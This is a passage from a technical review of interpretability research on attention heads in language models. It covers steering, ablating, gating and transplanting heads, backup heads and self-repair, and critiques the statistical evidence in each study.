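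Two experiments would show how much of the COMPASS gain comes from changing how the model answers. Researchers could start the unsteered model's answer with "To" and measure how much of the gain this recovers. They could also steer the heads but force the model to give only a number. If accuracy still rose, steering the heads would be doing more than getting the model to start a derivation.

### Heads for calculation and heads for second thoughts

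COMPASS includes no head ablation, but Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, both suppressed and steered the same heads on the same problems. They used GPT-4o to break questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each requiring one of eight "cognitive functions", such as retrieving information from a text or calculating. They then trained a classifier to predict from the heads' outputs which function a question needed, and called the heads that contributed most to a function's score its "cognitive heads". Llama-3.1-8B had 59 cognitive heads for calculation.

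To suppress a head, they multiplied its output by about 0.001, which is nearly the same as zero ablation. To steer it, they added a multiple of the difference between its average outputs on right and wrong answers, much as in COMPASS. They tested the calculation heads on 100 GSM8K problems and the retrieval heads on 49 questions about short texts.

| Model and test | Unmodified | Heads suppressed | Heads steered |
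|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82% | 38% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 64% | 34% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 94% | 34% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 91% | 37% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | 57.1% | 0% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, retrieval | 36.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, retrieval | 57.1% | 14.3% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, retrieval | 51.0% | 12.2% | 69.4% |

Suppressing the calculation heads lowered the score by 30 to 60 points, but steering them raised it by at most 2, which could easily be chance on 100 problems. Steering the heads for "semantic understanding" helped just as much. Steering the retrieval heads helped more, but on 49 questions the gains amount to between two and nine extra right answers.

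High starting scores can explain the small gains in the Qwen models, but not in the Llama models, which had 18 and 36 points left to gain. A better explanation may be that the models were already writing out their working, as they do in the examples that Ma and colleagues print. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a correctness direction added 17 points on GSM8K when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but only 2 here, and the final scores were almost the same (83.7% and 84%). This is consistent with steering mainly making a model write out its working, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the two experiments used different heads.

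It is also doubtful that the calculation heads are specific to calculation. Ma and colleagues give no results for random heads on these two tests. On their smaller questions, they measured how often the model's output stayed close to the original after they suppressed heads. For retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B, this was 8% with the retrieval heads suppressed and 85% with random ones. For calculation, the gap was much smaller, 66% against 83%. In Llama-3.2-3B, suppressing random heads changed the calculation answers more often than suppressing the calculation heads did.

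Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the term "cognitive head" differently in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*. They looked for heads linked to backtracking and checking in reasoning models, which write long solutions before they answer. They labelled each step of a solution by whether it contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and called a head cognitive if a probe could predict the label from the head's output.

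Subtracting the average output for backtracking steps from the 7% of heads with the highest probe accuracy made a small DeepSeek model backtrack less, and adding it made the model backtrack more. On one problem, the model took 17 steps normally, 12 with backtracking suppressed and 45 with it amplified, and was right each time. The same change to the 7% of heads with the lowest probe accuracy had little effect on the number of steps.

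The full method, CREST, removes the part of a head's output that lies along this average and rescales the rest to its original length. It changes about 38% of all heads. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it raised the small model's accuracy from 72.5% to 90.0% and shortened its solutions by 38%. The accuracy gain, by far the largest on the mathematics tests, amounts to seven problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, accuracy rose only from 84.0% to 84.8%.

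COMPASS helps models that write too little by making them write more, while CREST mostly shortens the answers of models that write thousands of tokens, with little or no loss of accuracy. Both change how a model answers, and whether that improves accuracy depends on how the model answered before steering.

### Heads that emerge in reasoning training

If heads can switch a model into working through a problem, training a model to reason might change which heads it uses. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared models before and after such training. It used a gradient-based approximation of activation patching to find each model's circuit for competition problems, and called a head "emergent" if it was in the circuit only after training. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to imitate worked solutions produced 34 emergent heads, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers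 on the same problems produced 19.

The compared prompts differed in how the answer began, for example "To determine the" for the original model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the trained one. A head could therefore be included in the circuit because it responds to a style of answering, even if it doesn't help with the mathematics.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned from a larger model's solutions. Zeroing five to ten of its emergent heads lowered its score on the AIME 2025 competition from 26.6% to 16.6% and on another competition, AMC, from 66.2% to 59.0%. Zeroing heads that were only in the original model's circuit lowered the AMC score more, to 53.0%. In the seven-billion-parameter version, zeroing the emergent heads lowered the AMC score but raised the other three measured scores. These results don't show that reasoning depends especially on the emergent heads. Some of the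 differences also amount to very few problems, since each AIME has only 30.

Ablation results also depend on the replacement value. When Park and colleagues piloted mean ablation on AMC, removing either five emergent heads or five of the original model's heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. They chose zero ablation partly because mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups.

They also took heads that had emerged in training and scaled them in the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to test whether strengthening them gives that model some of the benefits of training.

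| Change to the original model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13.3% | 38.5% | 56.0% |
| heads from imitation training × 1.3 | 0% | 37.3% | 58.2% |
| heads from reinforcement learning × 1.3 | 3.3% | 30.1% | 60.2% |
| heads from reinforcement learning × 0.5 | 3.3% | 42.1% | 63.0% |

Amplifying either group raised the MATH-500 score a little and lowered the other two scores. But halving the heads from reinforcement learning raised the MATH-500 score more than amplifying them did, and both changes lowered the AIME score by the same amount. The gain from amplification is therefore poor evidence that these heads were contributing too little. Park and colleagues report no control that applies these changes to randomly chosen heads.

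Zeroing the heads that emerged during imitation training reduced all three scores to almost zero. Park and colleagues also list this result under the original model. If they ran the test on that model, it already depended on these "emergent" heads before the training, and only their place in the traced circuit was new.

They also studied Qwen3-8B, which has a built-in switch between thinking through a problem and answering without thinking. Turning thinking on raised its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 80.0%, yet they found no attention heads that belonged only to the thinking circuit. That circuit largely overlapped with the one for answering without thinking.

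## Heads whose removal raises accuracy

Several experiments have improved accuracy by weakening or removing heads. Lee and colleagues multiplied harmful heads by 0.9 and made a model better at finding one line in a long text, and Park and colleagues raised a mathematics score by halving a group of heads. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, zeroed at most three of the 576 heads in SmolLM3, a small open model, and raised its accuracy on arithmetic from 70.4% to 83.5%. If ablation alone can raise accuracy this much, boosting one head may help partly by counteracting interference from others.

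### Most heads are dispensable, but a few are not

In early work on how many attention heads a model needs, Michel, Levy and Neubig (*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, 2019) zeroed heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model. Removing a head changed the BLEU score significantly (p < 0.01) for only eight of the 96 encoder heads, and four of those removals raised it, by at most 0.24 points from a baseline of 36.05. These gains are unlikely to all be due to chance, since 96 tests at this threshold should produce only about one false positive.

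Michel and colleagues then removed many heads together, starting with those to which the model's loss was least sensitive. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads before its score noticeably fell, and BERT, an early model for classifying text, could lose about 40%. They measured sensitivity as the average absolute slope of the loss with respect to small changes in a head's output. Without the absolute value, a head that helps on some texts and harms on others would look unimportant. But taking the absolute value removes the slope's sign, so high sensitivity doesn't show whether a head is helpful or harmful.

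Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. They kept training the encoder while a penalty on the number of active heads switched most of them off, so the remaining heads could adapt. The result therefore shows how few heads such a model can work with, but not how many the original could lose without retraining. The last heads removed mostly had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

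Some skills depend heavily on very few heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found such heads without testing each one separately. They zeroed a random subset of heads, measured accuracy, and repeated this with 100 or more different subsets. They then fitted the results with

accuracy ≈ β₀ + Σ_h x_h r_h

where β₀ is the normal accuracy, r_h is 1 if head h was off and 0 otherwise, and x_h estimates the effect of removing that head. The fitting method, Lasso, penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to zero, which suits a task that depends on only a few heads.

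Zeroing the five heads with the most negative coefficients lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 60.5 points in Qwen2.5-7B, while the average score on four general tests fell by only about one point in each model. Programming ability was less concentrated in a few heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing five lowered the score by 11.7 points. The models did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept these heads and removed most of the others, so these heads are not sufficient alone.

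They also found "universal" heads, which they left out of these sets because removing one damages many skills. Removing one such head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the model's mathematics score by 40.5 points and its programming score by 43.5, but raised its average score for swearing and rhyming by 21.3. Models often repeat themselves after losing a universal head, so the higher score may not mean that the rhymes got better.

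### Searching for heads to remove

In Bair and colleagues' equation, a positive coefficient would mark a head whose removal helps. Two of those researchers, Bair and Kolter, searched for such heads more directly in the study with Nguyen. They zeroed each head alone, measured accuracy on a discovery set of questions, and kept the ten heads whose removal helped most. They then tested all 45 pairs and 120 trios of those ten, chose the best set of one, two or three heads, and measured how removing that set changed accuracy on separate test questions.

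For SmolLM3, this shortcut takes 741 evaluations, while testing every possible trio would take about 32 million. It can miss heads that raise accuracy only when removed together, so a better set may exist.

The table gives accuracy on the test questions before and after removal. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, in HellaSwag the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and MBPP contains short programming problems. SmolLM3 ran with its reasoning mode off.

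| Task | Test questions | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | 70.40% → 83.50% (+13.10) | 89.50% → 90.90% (+1.40) | 68.00% → 74.30% (+6.30) |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 82.57% → 84.92% (+2.35) | 80.21% → 82.35% (+2.14) | 78.72% → 81.25% (+2.54) |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.75% → 77.05% (+1.29) | 75.02% → 76.66% (+1.63) | 71.64% → 73.78% (+2.14) |
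| MBPP | 500 | 50.40% → 52.00% (+1.60) | 60.40% → 62.20% (+1.80) | 47.80% → 53.00% (+5.20) |

Some of these gains are too small to mean much individually. On MBPP, SmolLM3 solved only eight more problems and Qwen only nine. But accuracy rose in all twelve cases, which would happen about once in 4,000 tries if each removal were equally likely to help or hurt on new questions.

The results don't show whether removing the heads makes SmolLM3 better at calculating or only more likely to give its answer in the expected form. The main results also don't include a control that removes random heads, so removing almost any three heads might help as much.

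### Why the search needs separate test questions

A search over hundreds of heads will find some that seem harmful even if none are. Suppose that removing any head changes 4% of the answers at random, on average correcting as many as it spoils. On 100 questions, the net change would have a standard deviation of 2 points. If 576 such heads were tested, removing the one that seemed most harmful would appear to raise accuracy by about 6 points by chance.

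Using more questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Nguyen and colleagues used 2,000 discovery questions for every task except MBPP. With that many, removing the useless head that scores best by chance would still appear to add about 1.4 points, which is as large as some of the gains in the table. Testing pairs and trios adds more candidates, which makes a large chance gain more likely. On new questions, the expected gain from removing a useless head is zero, so a separate test set shows how much of the apparent gain is real.

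Chance in selecting heads matters much less when the effect is very large. Bair and colleagues chose their mathematics heads with only 100 GSM8K questions, but chance in that selection can't explain a loss of 40 points on the full test.

Testing heads on separate questions from the same benchmark does not show whether they matter for the skill or only for that benchmark. Removing the heads that Bair and colleagues found with GSM8K also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple arithmetic by 60.2 points. When Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on a second dataset from a different source, the effects correlated with the original ones at above 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet established how much their chosen heads, or the gains, would change with a different discovery set.

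### How training could produce a harmful head

Nguyen and colleagues show how training could leave a model with a head that makes it worse at a task. They use a very small attention model with three heads, trained on two tasks that conflict. The inputs U, V and W are each +1 or −1 at random, and a, b and c are fixed positive numbers. In task A, the model receives U and V and should answer bV, ignoring U. In task B, it receives U and W and should answer aU + cW.

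The model's answer always has the form w₀U + w₁V + w₂W, with a missing input counted as zero. Its average squared errors are

error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

Task A requires w₀ = 0 and task B requires w₀ = a. Training weights the tasks equally, so the best compromise is w₀ = a/2. If a = 2, then w₀ = 1 and the error on each task is 1. Removing U's contribution would lower the error on A to 0 but raise the error on B to 4, so training keeps U.

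Removing a single head has exactly this effect if that head carries all of U and nothing else. The training loss depends only on the totals w₀, w₁ and w₂, so the three heads could share them in any way. But Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from very small random weights puts almost all of each total into one head. Each head's share is essentially a product of four trained numbers, so a head that starts with a slightly larger share grows faster and corrects the error before the others catch up.

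A random head wins each input, independently of the other inputs. The head that carries U therefore carries neither V nor W with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it carries W as well as U, removing it still helps task A, which doesn't use W, but harms task B even more.

The theorems make strong assumptions. The model receives U, V and W as separate features, and its matrices can't mix them. The data contain no noise, and each training step uses the exact average over all possible inputs. The model also has no way to use U differently in the two tasks. A language model can often tell from the prompt which task it faces, so it may not need one compromise for both. Nguyen and colleagues present their theory as one possible explanation and don't claim that it accounts for the gains in real models.

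The theory predicts that removing a harmful head will damage some other task. Their results don't test this, because they give each set's effect only on the task the researchers chose it for. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) does report such a trade-off, in a study of models' tendency to favour words already in the prompt. Masking 2% to 4% of heads raised accuracy on questions with added context by 1.5 to 7.9 points in five of six models, but lowered accuracy without context by 2.3 points on average. Masking random heads barely changed the tendency to favour words in the prompt.

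### Sorting heads with learned gates

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, assess all the heads together instead of one at a time. They multiply each head's output by a gate G_h between 0 and 1 and train only the gates, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Training minimises

−log P(right text) − λ Σ_h logit(G_h)

where the first term is summed over the training examples. The logit is large and positive for a gate near 1 and large and negative for a gate near 0, within limits set by the researchers.

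With λ = 0, training tends to open the gates of helpful heads and close those of harmful ones. But an irrelevant head's gate doesn't affect the loss, so it may stay open simply because it started that way. Nam and colleagues therefore continue training twice from the same starting point, once with a positive λ that pushes every gate gently towards 1 (giving the values G⁺) and once with a negative λ that pushes every gate towards 0 (giving G⁻). An irrelevant head's gate follows the push both times, but the gate of a head that affects the task resists it in one direction.

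| Type of head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

For example, a head with gates of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.81 for irrelevance and 0.1 for each of the other roles. A head with gates of 0.1 and 0.05 scores 0.9 for interference.

To check the scores, Nam and colleagues set individual gates to 0 or 1 while the others kept their G⁺ values. The right text became more probable when they closed the gates of interfering heads and less probable when they closed those of facilitating heads. Closing the gates of irrelevant heads changed little. These results confirm the labels in a model whose other heads are already gated, but a head might behave differently in the unmodified model.

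The labels depend on the other heads. Nam and colleagues repeated the training ten times with different random seeds and counted a head as having a role if it scored at least 0.5. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run | Interfering in every run | Interfering in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
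| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

Almost no head interferes in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. If two sets can each produce the right answer but disrupt one another, heads in one set will appear to interfere in a run that settles on the other. A head is therefore harmful or necessary only in a particular configuration. Because the gates can't exceed 1, this method also can't find latent heads.

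In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) suspect a similar competition in models that complete Java code. They trained a classifier to predict from attention patterns whether a completion would be correct, then zeroed the heads that most influenced the classifier. On 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect completions, this produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers when predicting the end of a line. They tried zeroing many different numbers of heads on the same completions, so this best result probably overstates the gain somewhat.

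Removing a few heads raised accuracy whether their patterns had predicted right answers or wrong ones, so how well a head predicts success doesn't show whether removing it will help. Removing hundreds of these heads turned every right answer wrong, while removing random heads caused a more gradual decline. Katzy and colleagues think that removing a few heads ends competition between circuits, and that removing too many destroys the last working circuit. They have not tested this explanation.

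### Removing heads instead of giving instructions

Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* that keeping some heads and masking the rest can make a model perform a specific task without an instruction. They call the heads a task needs its "functional pathway" and report that suppressing heads outside it can improve performance.

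Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AHAMask*, apply the method to models that answer questions about recordings. They start with every head on and train one number per head on labelled examples. After training, they keep the heads whose number is zero or more and set the output of the rest to zero. The resulting mask is the same for every recording. The table gives accuracy. The random masks keep as many heads as the trained ones.

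| Model and task | With instruction | No instruction | Random mask | Trained mask | Heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN, speaker's gender | 96.79% | 0% | 0% | 98.05% | 1,259 of 1,600 |
| SALMONN, emotion | 69.70% | 0% | 0% | 70.02% | 1,146 of 1,600 |
| Qwen2Audio-Instruct, speaker's gender | 91.03% | 0% | 0% | 94.43% | 565 of 1,024 |
| Qwen2Audio-Base, speaker's gender | 72.37% | 0% | 0% | 89.24% | 633 of 1,024 |
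| Qwen2Audio-Base, same speaker or not | 49.24% | 0% | 0% | 85.75% | 797 of 1,024 |

The scores of 0% presumably come from a model that isn't answering the question, since guessing a speaker's gender would be right about half the time. The comparison with instructions is more informative. The mask adds little when the model already follows instructions well, and much more in Qwen2Audio-Base, which wasn't given extra training to follow them. Instructions sometimes work better than masks. When Qwen2Audio-Base transcribed clear speech, it got 1.77% of words wrong with an instruction and 3.11% with the mask. Masks also transfer poorly between related models. Qwen2Audio-Instruct scored 0% with the gender mask from Qwen2Audio-Base.

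Todd and colleagues specified a model's task by adding the average outputs of a few heads, and these masks specify it by removing outputs. In both cases the researchers supply information about the task. Ablation adds no vector, but the choice of which heads to remove can carry up to one bit of information per head for a trained mask. Nguyen and colleagues' choice of at most three heads out of 576 carries only about 25 bits. That is enough to favour one way of answering over another, but far too little to contain the answers to thousands of test questions.

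### When boosting outweighs an interfering head

If removing one head can raise accuracy, a gain from boosting another doesn't show that the boosted head was too weak, because the boost may only compensate for the first head's interference. Suppose a helpful head adds 0.5 to the right answer's margin and an interfering head subtracts 0.8, leaving −0.3. Doubling the helpful head's output raises the margin to +0.2, but removing the interfering head raises it to +0.5.

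Normalisation strengthens this effect. It rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so increasing one head's output also reduces the relative weight of everything else in the stream, including any interference.

Interference might also explain some of the wrong answers to two-step questions that Kim and colleagues corrected by amplifying heads. Their ablation filter would have discarded any interfering head. Running Nguyen and colleagues' search on these wrong answers, with separate questions for the final test, would show whether removing a few heads corrects the same errors as amplification.

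In Park and colleagues' experiment, halving a set of heads raised the model's MATH-500 score, and so did amplifying the same heads. Interference alone doesn't explain this, because if a head pushed every answer in the same direction, only one of these changes could help. The two changes may correct answers to different questions, or any disturbance to those heads may change the model's answers.

Some interventions remove and boost at once. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied prompts with irrelevant text, such as "Computers are useful" before a question about the capital of Germany. They stopped about ten heads in each model from attending to the added text at the position where the model predicts its answer. The blocked attention then moves to the rest of the prompt. Let P be the part of the head's output that comes from the blocked text, R the part that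 comes from everything else, and a the share of attention that the blocked text received. With the head's inputs unchanged, its output changes by

−P + [a / (1 − a)] R

If a is 0.6, the head loses P and the rest of its output, R, becomes 2.5 times as large. Kukreja and colleagues tested these two effects separately. Removing P accounted for most of the drop in support for words from the irrelevant text, while amplifying R increased the heads' direct support for the right answer. Multiplying the heads' whole output by the same factor did not reproduce the benefit, presumably because this also amplifies P.

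They chose the heads using simple factual questions, then applied the same mask to four other tests, including mathematics problems and questions about medical abstracts. On average, the mask recovered 57% of the accuracy the models had lost because of irrelevant material. Masking twenty heads, including some that also read useful context, recovered only 30.5%.

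## Picking the right name: backup heads, and a weak head that amplification does not help

GPT-2 small normally relies on three attention heads to supply the answer in a simple naming task. When researchers ablate all three, the model does almost as well as before, because other heads take over. Ablation therefore makes the three heads look much less important than they are. Boosting can also miss an important head. In Pythia models early in training, multiplying one head's output by up to 16 barely helped with the same task, but giving that head its weights from the end of training made the models prefer the right name.

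### The name-choice circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". (Mąka and colleagues used the same kind of sentence when they forced heads' attention.) The model gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

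Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads that solves the task roughly by finding all the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the one that remains. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where the repeated name appeared. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this record to turn the attention of later heads, called name movers, away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

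The S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name indirectly, by changing where the name movers attend. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position of the repeated name mattered more than its identity. Reversing only the position information lowered the difference to −0.99, while reversing only the identity lowered it to 1.77.

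Two other heads, called negative name movers, also attend to the right name but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### Backup heads

To check for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers at once. They took the averages from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name comes next but not which name it is. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

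Eight other heads, which had contributed little before, now supplied much of the answer. Wang and colleagues call them backup name movers. Four of them behave much like the ordinary name movers. The other four fit that pattern less closely, and one of them, for example, attends mainly to the first "John". The negative name movers also opposed the right name less than before.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the ablation and found a somewhat larger drop in the logit difference, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then ablated the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, making the total drop about 0.85 instead of 0.28.

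Ablating heads one at a time also misses the backups themselves, since they do little while the name movers are working. Gong and colleagues therefore score each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the name movers are gone:

score = (effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers) − (effect of ablating it in the normal model)

This score ranks a random head from the eight known backups above a random head from the rest about 94% of the time. Ordinary single-head ablation does so about 60% of the time, and chance is 50%. As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads instead of the name movers. Removing these sets did similar damage, but the figure dropped to about 40%. The method works only if researchers already know which heads to remove first.

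Like a latent head, a backup head contributes little in the normal model. But its response when the name movers are ablated doesn't show that boosting it would help when they are working. Copying its output from the ablated run into a normal run would test that.

### How complete the repair is

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

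They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer with how much that answer's score fell after ablation. For middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 1.0 would lower the answer's score by 0.3. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more. In other cases, MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less.

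Factual prompts and whole layers might both be special cases. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They define self-repair as the drop in the correct token's score expected from the head's direct contribution, minus the actual drop. If a head contributes 0.5 to that score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

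Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in every family of models they tested, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly. Other components could make up for most of a head's contribution on one token and almost none on another. On some tokens, the score of the right answer even rose after ablation. They think ablation can still find most of the important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest, but may misclassify borderline ones.

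Some self-repair involves no other head or MLP block at all. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the final normalisation step then scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right token's score is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and normalisation scales the rest up by 2%. The score changes by

0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

so the model loses less than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this as a rough figure. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream the most.

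### Taking over or easing off

Some self-repair has a simpler explanation than a head starting a new job when another fails, which is what the term "backup" suggests. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's score. Once researchers ablate the heads that copy the name, head 10.7 has less to suppress. This reduced suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task.

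Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair works this way in general. They vary the signal from an important component with a number λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it has the value from a prompt with the opposite answer. They then fit the contribution of a later component with a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

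Suppose b is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The later component contributes −1 in the normal model and +0.5 when λ is 0. An ablation study would report that it had become a backup, but the same linear rule gives both contributions. In GPT-2 small, the method could be applied to ten heads in the name-choice circuit, and seven of them fit such a line, all with a negative γ. The main evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four larger models, where 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose these components because their outputs were related to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

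The two kinds of response can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia-410M made backup heads contribute more and reduced copy suppression almost to zero.

If Ahmad and colleagues' linear rule held beyond λ = 1, amplifying a helpful head would also increase the opposition to it, and boosting would understate the head's usefulness just as ablation does. This remains a prediction because they tested only weakened and reversed signals. Rushing and Nanda provide a little support for it. When they tripled the output of a head in GPT-2 medium and added it to the stream that the same head reads, the head's own contribution fell.

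### A model that prefers the wrong name

Self-repair concerns heads that already work, but Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a head that had yet to develop. They gave the name-choice task to copies of Pythia models that the developers had saved at different points in training.

The 160-million-parameter model gets worse at the task before it gets better. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, it prefers the right name in only 31.7% of sentences (guessing would give 50%). The average logit difference is −0.753, compared with +3.790 at the end of training. The model's predictions on ordinary text improve throughout this dip. Nine other training runs, with a different random seed, data order or set of starting weights, also fall below 50%. These figures compare only the two names. At the low point, the model's most probable next word is neither of them in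 98.7% of cases.

Dahiya and Blondin first looked for heads that cause the wrong preference. In the 160M model, they found 21 of 144 heads whose replacement helped on one set of sentences. On new sentences, replacing the outputs of all 21 with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804, roughly the size of the original deficit. The same procedure raised it by 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model.

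Another test showed that these heads copy names. Dahiya and Blondin replaced only what the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, using vectors from a sentence with a different name there. In the 160M model, the repeated name's score fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's score rose by 2.3.

They also built 200 control sets from heads in the same layers with similar attention and output. Replacing a control set changed the logit difference by at most 0.056, compared with 1.092 for the copying heads on the same sentences. In a second 160M model that they trained themselves, the figures were 0.319 for the copying heads and 0.316 for the best control set, so the evidence for these particular heads is weaker there.

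Ablating the copying heads by replacing them also improves performance. But the benefit becomes smaller and inconsistent later in training, so these heads are harmful only at a certain stage.

### Amplifying and transplanting a head

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the head that does the most to correct the preference by the end of training. They replaced each head's output in the finished model with its average and chose the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. In the 160M model, this is head 8.9. From the last word, it puts 93% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name. Its output lowers that name's score directly, whereas GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads change where other heads attend.

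At the low point, the same head gives the second mention only 0.9% of its attention. Its direct effect on the repeated name's score is −0.034, compared with −6.22 at the end of training. The head might already be doing the right thing, but too weakly, or it might not be doing it yet.

Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early head's output by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to −0.744, −0.720, −0.655 and −0.535. Even at 16 times the normal output, the right name had the higher logit in only 36.3% of sentences. In the 410M model, multiplying the corresponding head's output by 16 gave 32.7%.

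They then returned the head to its normal strength and replaced its weights with those from the end of training. These weights include the matrices that determine where the head attends, what it reads and what it writes. They left the rest of the early model unchanged, and the head computed its output from that model's internal values. The table gives the logit difference in each condition.

| Model | Early | Early, head × 16 | Early, mature weights | End of training | End of training, head replaced by its average |
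|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | −0.535 | +0.849 | +3.790 | +1.131 |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | −0.590 | +1.876 | +3.093 | +1.337 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | not tested | +0.984 | +3.226 | +1.634 |

The transplant recovered 35%, 68% and 41% of the total improvement in the three models. Accuracy rose to 68.7%, 89.3% and 81.0%. In the 410M model, also transplanting eight heads that promote the right name raised the share recovered from 68% to 88%.

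To test whether mature weights help wherever they are inserted, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight randomly chosen heads together as a control, which recovered −5%, 11% and 6%. The control replaced eight times as many weights as the single-head transplant, but they chose its heads from outside the 20 that most strongly promote the right name. It shows that mature weights don't help everywhere, but not that the suppressing head is the only head where they help.

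In a separate experiment, Dahiya and Blondin transferred outputs instead of weights. They ran the finished model on a sentence, recorded the suppressing head's output and inserted it into the early model on the same sentence. This raised the logit difference by 0.583 in the 160M model and 0.752 in the 410M model. They did the same with a norm-matched control head, whose output vector has nearly the same length as the suppressing head's, and the logit difference changed by +0.013 and −0.351. The benefit must therefore come from the direction of the suppressing head's output and not just its length.

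The finished models also depend partly on this head. Replacing the head's output with its average removes 59%, 46% and 42% of the total improvement, and accuracy stays at 78% or higher. In the 410M model, transplanting the head into the early model improves performance more than ablating it in the finished model reduces it. Self-repair in the finished model could explain this, but the 160M model shows the opposite pattern, so there is no general rule.

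### What the failed amplification rules out

Scaling a head changes the size of its output but not where it attends. At the low point, the output of head 8.9 at the last word is approximately

a_h = 0.009 v_second + 0.991 v_other

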